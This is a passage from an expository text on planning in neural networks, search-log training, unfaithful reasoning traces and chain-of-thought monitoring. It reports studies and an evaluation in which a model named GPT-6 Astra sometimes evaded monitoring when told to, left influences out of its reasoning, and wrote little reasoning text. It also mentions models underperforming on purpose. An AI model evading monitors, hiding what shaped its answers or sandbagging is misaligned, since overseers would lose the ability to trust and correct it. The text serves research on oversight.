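To separate these explanations, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. So although the network takes the shorter route in most levels, it does not choose that route because it is shorter. The greedy search on the three-block task gave a similar result, but an auditor could find the true reason for its choice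 in the log.

Examining the weights also helped explain and fix a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, where the path values faded before the two ends could meet. Increasing the relevant weights by 20% raised the width of the largest zigzag levels the network could solve from 15 squares to 25. Larger increases could make the network get stuck on a wrong path.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels or explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. They found similar channels and weights in four more networks trained from different starting points, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. But all of these networks have the same design, with activations laid out like the board, which makes them easier to inspect than most networks, including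 language models.

### Planning ahead inside language models

A language model produces one token at a time, so it isn't obvious that the model represents anything beyond the next one. Rhyme is a simple test because the word that ends a line limits what can come before it. When Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

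Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the opposite. They broke the activations down into *features*, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, the line ended in "green". The same changes at other positions had no effect.

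This resembles means-ends analysis in that the chosen end influences the steps towards it. But the plan covers one line of verse, and the finding is about one model.

Later studies with simpler methods have had mixed results. *What's the plan?* reports that researchers can change the rhyme in many models by adding a suitable vector to the activations. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from another run, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. The other models didn't use the information that the probes had found there.

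*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter definition, under which a representation counts as planning only if it helps cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, some models have a feature for "accountant" that makes them write "an" rather than "a" before the word, and removing the feature changes the output. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even large models rarely plan far ahead.

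None of this explains how Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans with hundreds of actions. The model may do much of that planning in its reasoning text, where it can write down a state and reread it later. The text is the obvious place to study such planning, if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Training a model on search logs

Ordinary reasoning text is hard to check because it has no exact rules. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small language models to write logs of A* searches. The task was to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a grid, the log of an A* search on it, and the resulting path. The log recorded each time A* added a square to its list of candidates or expanded one, along with the cost so far and the estimated distance to the goal.

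The researchers then checked the two parts of the output separately. A path was valid if it led to the goal without crossing a wall. A program checked each log by carrying out the logged operations one at a time. It rejected the log if, for instance, the model expanded a square that wasn't on the list, never reached the goal, or gave a final path that differed from the one in the log.

They also trained models on swapped logs, pairing each grid with another grid's log. These logs had the right format but did not record the search on the grid they were paired with. The table gives results, in percent, on new grids of the same kind as the training grids.

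| Training data | Valid paths | Valid logs among answers with valid paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mazes without loops, no logs | 10.0 | – |
| Mazes without loops, correct logs | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Mazes without loops, swapped logs | 83.3 | 0 |
| Random walls, correct logs | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| Random walls, swapped logs | 89.1 | 0 |

Training with logs helped a lot, even when the logs were for the wrong grid. The models trained on swapped logs wrote only incorrect logs, yet they did at least as well in both rows as the models trained on correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text, and report largely consistent results.

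It isn't clear why irrelevant logs help. When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, the models' accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped logs grew. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. They speculate that the extra tokens act as an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely.

Further training with rewards for correct answers sometimes weakened the connection between log and path. For the model trained on random walls and correct logs, the share of valid paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model for mazes without loops also found more paths, and its logs stayed about 98% valid. Training on results alone therefore doesn't always make logs less valid, but it doesn't reward the model for keeping them valid.

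On mazes like those in training, the model trained on mazes without loops wrote longer logs where A* needed more steps. This relationship disappeared on grids with random walls, so a longer log wasn't a reliable sign of a harder task either.

These experiments show that a trace can improve a model's answers without recording how the model reached them, but they don't show that the models trained on correct logs ignored those logs. The researchers could have tested this by changing a log halfway through and checking whether the path changed too, as in the Sokoban interventions.

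### Leaving out what influenced the answer

Large reasoning models write in ordinary language, so no program can check their text in the same way. Researchers can still test whether the text mentions a known influence on the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

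So in most cases the text gave a reason for the answer but omitted one that had affected it. This doesn't mean that reasoning text is wrong 60 to 75% of the time. A model can use a hint on an easy question without writing about it, whereas a long plan may depend on states the model has written down.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

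Another approach is to change the reasoning text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then looked at how the answer changed. If an inserted mistake makes no difference, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. How much the answer depends on the reasoning varies with the model and the task, so a good result on logic puzzles is weak evidence about block tasks.

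### Monitoring reasoning text while it remains informative

An imperfect record can still be useful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should monitor reasoning text for signs of intended misbehaviour, as well as using other safety methods. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They also warn that changes in training or model design could make the text less informative, and ask developers to take this into account.

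For this purpose, the text needs to be *monitorable*, meaning that a reader can use it to detect the behaviour in question, but it doesn't have to be faithful in every detail. If a coding agent writes that it will copy the expected answers from a file, a monitor can flag this even if the rest of the text is a poor account of how the model chose its commands. *Lie to Me* cites work on the opposite case, in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

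The case for monitoring is strongest on difficult tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that a model has to write out part of its work when a task is hard enough, so it can't easily leave out the relevant steps. The paper proposes two measures that another language model can score with little compute. *Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow the text, and *coverage* is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. A text could score well on both without being the real cause of the answer, and the swapped logs are an extreme example of this.

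Valmeekam and colleagues are much more sceptical, arguing that monitorability may be an illusion because nobody has a theory of how the meaning of the text causes the answer. They recommend that an independent program check the result in safety-critical uses. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) makes a similar case, citing the experiments with A* logs.

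For a classical plan, their advice is clearly right, because a validator can check whether the plan works without using any reasoning text. The advice is less helpful when the behaviour is hard to judge from the result. If a model does badly on a test, for example, its answers alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. Monitoring the reasoning text seems worthwhile in such cases, as long as nobody treats a lack of warning signs as proof that nothing is wrong.

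#### A less monitorable model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, says that the model's monitorability decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evaluation, in which a second model monitored Astra and answered questions about its behaviour, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer. The monitor's score combined the share of real cases it caught with the share of harmless ones it correctly cleared, so it couldn't score well by flagging everything.

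| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning text only | Lower at most lengths of text |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop occurred because Astra more often wrote little or no reasoning text, which left the monitor with less evidence. When both models wrote long texts, the gap narrowed but didn't disappear. In one set of health questions, information in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning text gave a reason that appeared independent of that information, as in the experiment with hints. However, Astra's final answers to these questions cited the information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

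OpenAI also measured how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rate was 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Reasoning text is weaker evidence when the model has more control over it. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

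OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. But the drop in the table comes from tests in which the model wasn't told to hide anything, so instructions to evade can't have caused it.

The cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning text isn't known. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a *looped* design, in which a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token, allowing more computation without more text. OpenAI is fairly sure that changes in the design don't explain the greater control. The experts who spoke to Fortune mainly worried that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

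The Sokoban network also repeats its layers, and it writes no text. Researchers still found its plan, but they needed two detailed studies of one type of small network. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations, and that there is real uncertainty about whether such efforts will be enough.

### When the plan and the trace disagree

Suppose a language model gives the correct six-action plan for the three-block task, but its reasoning includes the false statement that C is on B. The auditor can conclude that the reasoning, as written, doesn't justify the plan and shouldn't be used to explain it. The mistake may be a harmless slip, or the whole reasoning text may have had little to do with the plan. The auditor can't tell which from the invalid trace alone, and the mistake isn't evidence that the model meant to mislead anyone.

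How much an invalid trace says about the plan depends on the model. In the grid experiments, every invalid path counted as having an invalid log, because a valid log had to lead to the same path as the answer. This makes it possible to work out how often an invalid log came with a valid path:

| Model trained on correct logs | Valid paths among answers with invalid logs |
| --- | --- |
| Mazes without loops | 8% |
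| Random walls | 20% |
| Random walls, after training with rewards | 82% |

For the first model, an invalid log was a good warning that the path was wrong. The other model, after training with rewards, usually produced a valid path even when its log was invalid. An auditor who relied on such a warning would have to measure its reliability again whenever the developer retrained the model.

In the reverse case, the trace is valid but the plan is invalid. The reasoning might work through all six actions correctly, while the final answer leaves out "put down C". The result is the five-action relaxed plan, which a validator would reject. The auditor can conclude that the model didn't simply copy its answer from its reasoning, and can extract the six actions from the trace and validate those instead.

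If the trace and the plan are both valid, the trace is a possible explanation of the plan, but not necessarily the real one. Even in the grid experiments, the listed checks cover whether each operation was allowed, not whether the model expanded the squares in the order A* would. To test whether the trace affects the plan, an auditor could change "C is on A" to "A is clear" partway through the trace and let the model continue. If the plan then leaves C where it is, the model was relying on that sentence. If the plan still starts by unstacking C, the sentence may have played no part, or the model may have used the original task to correct the error.
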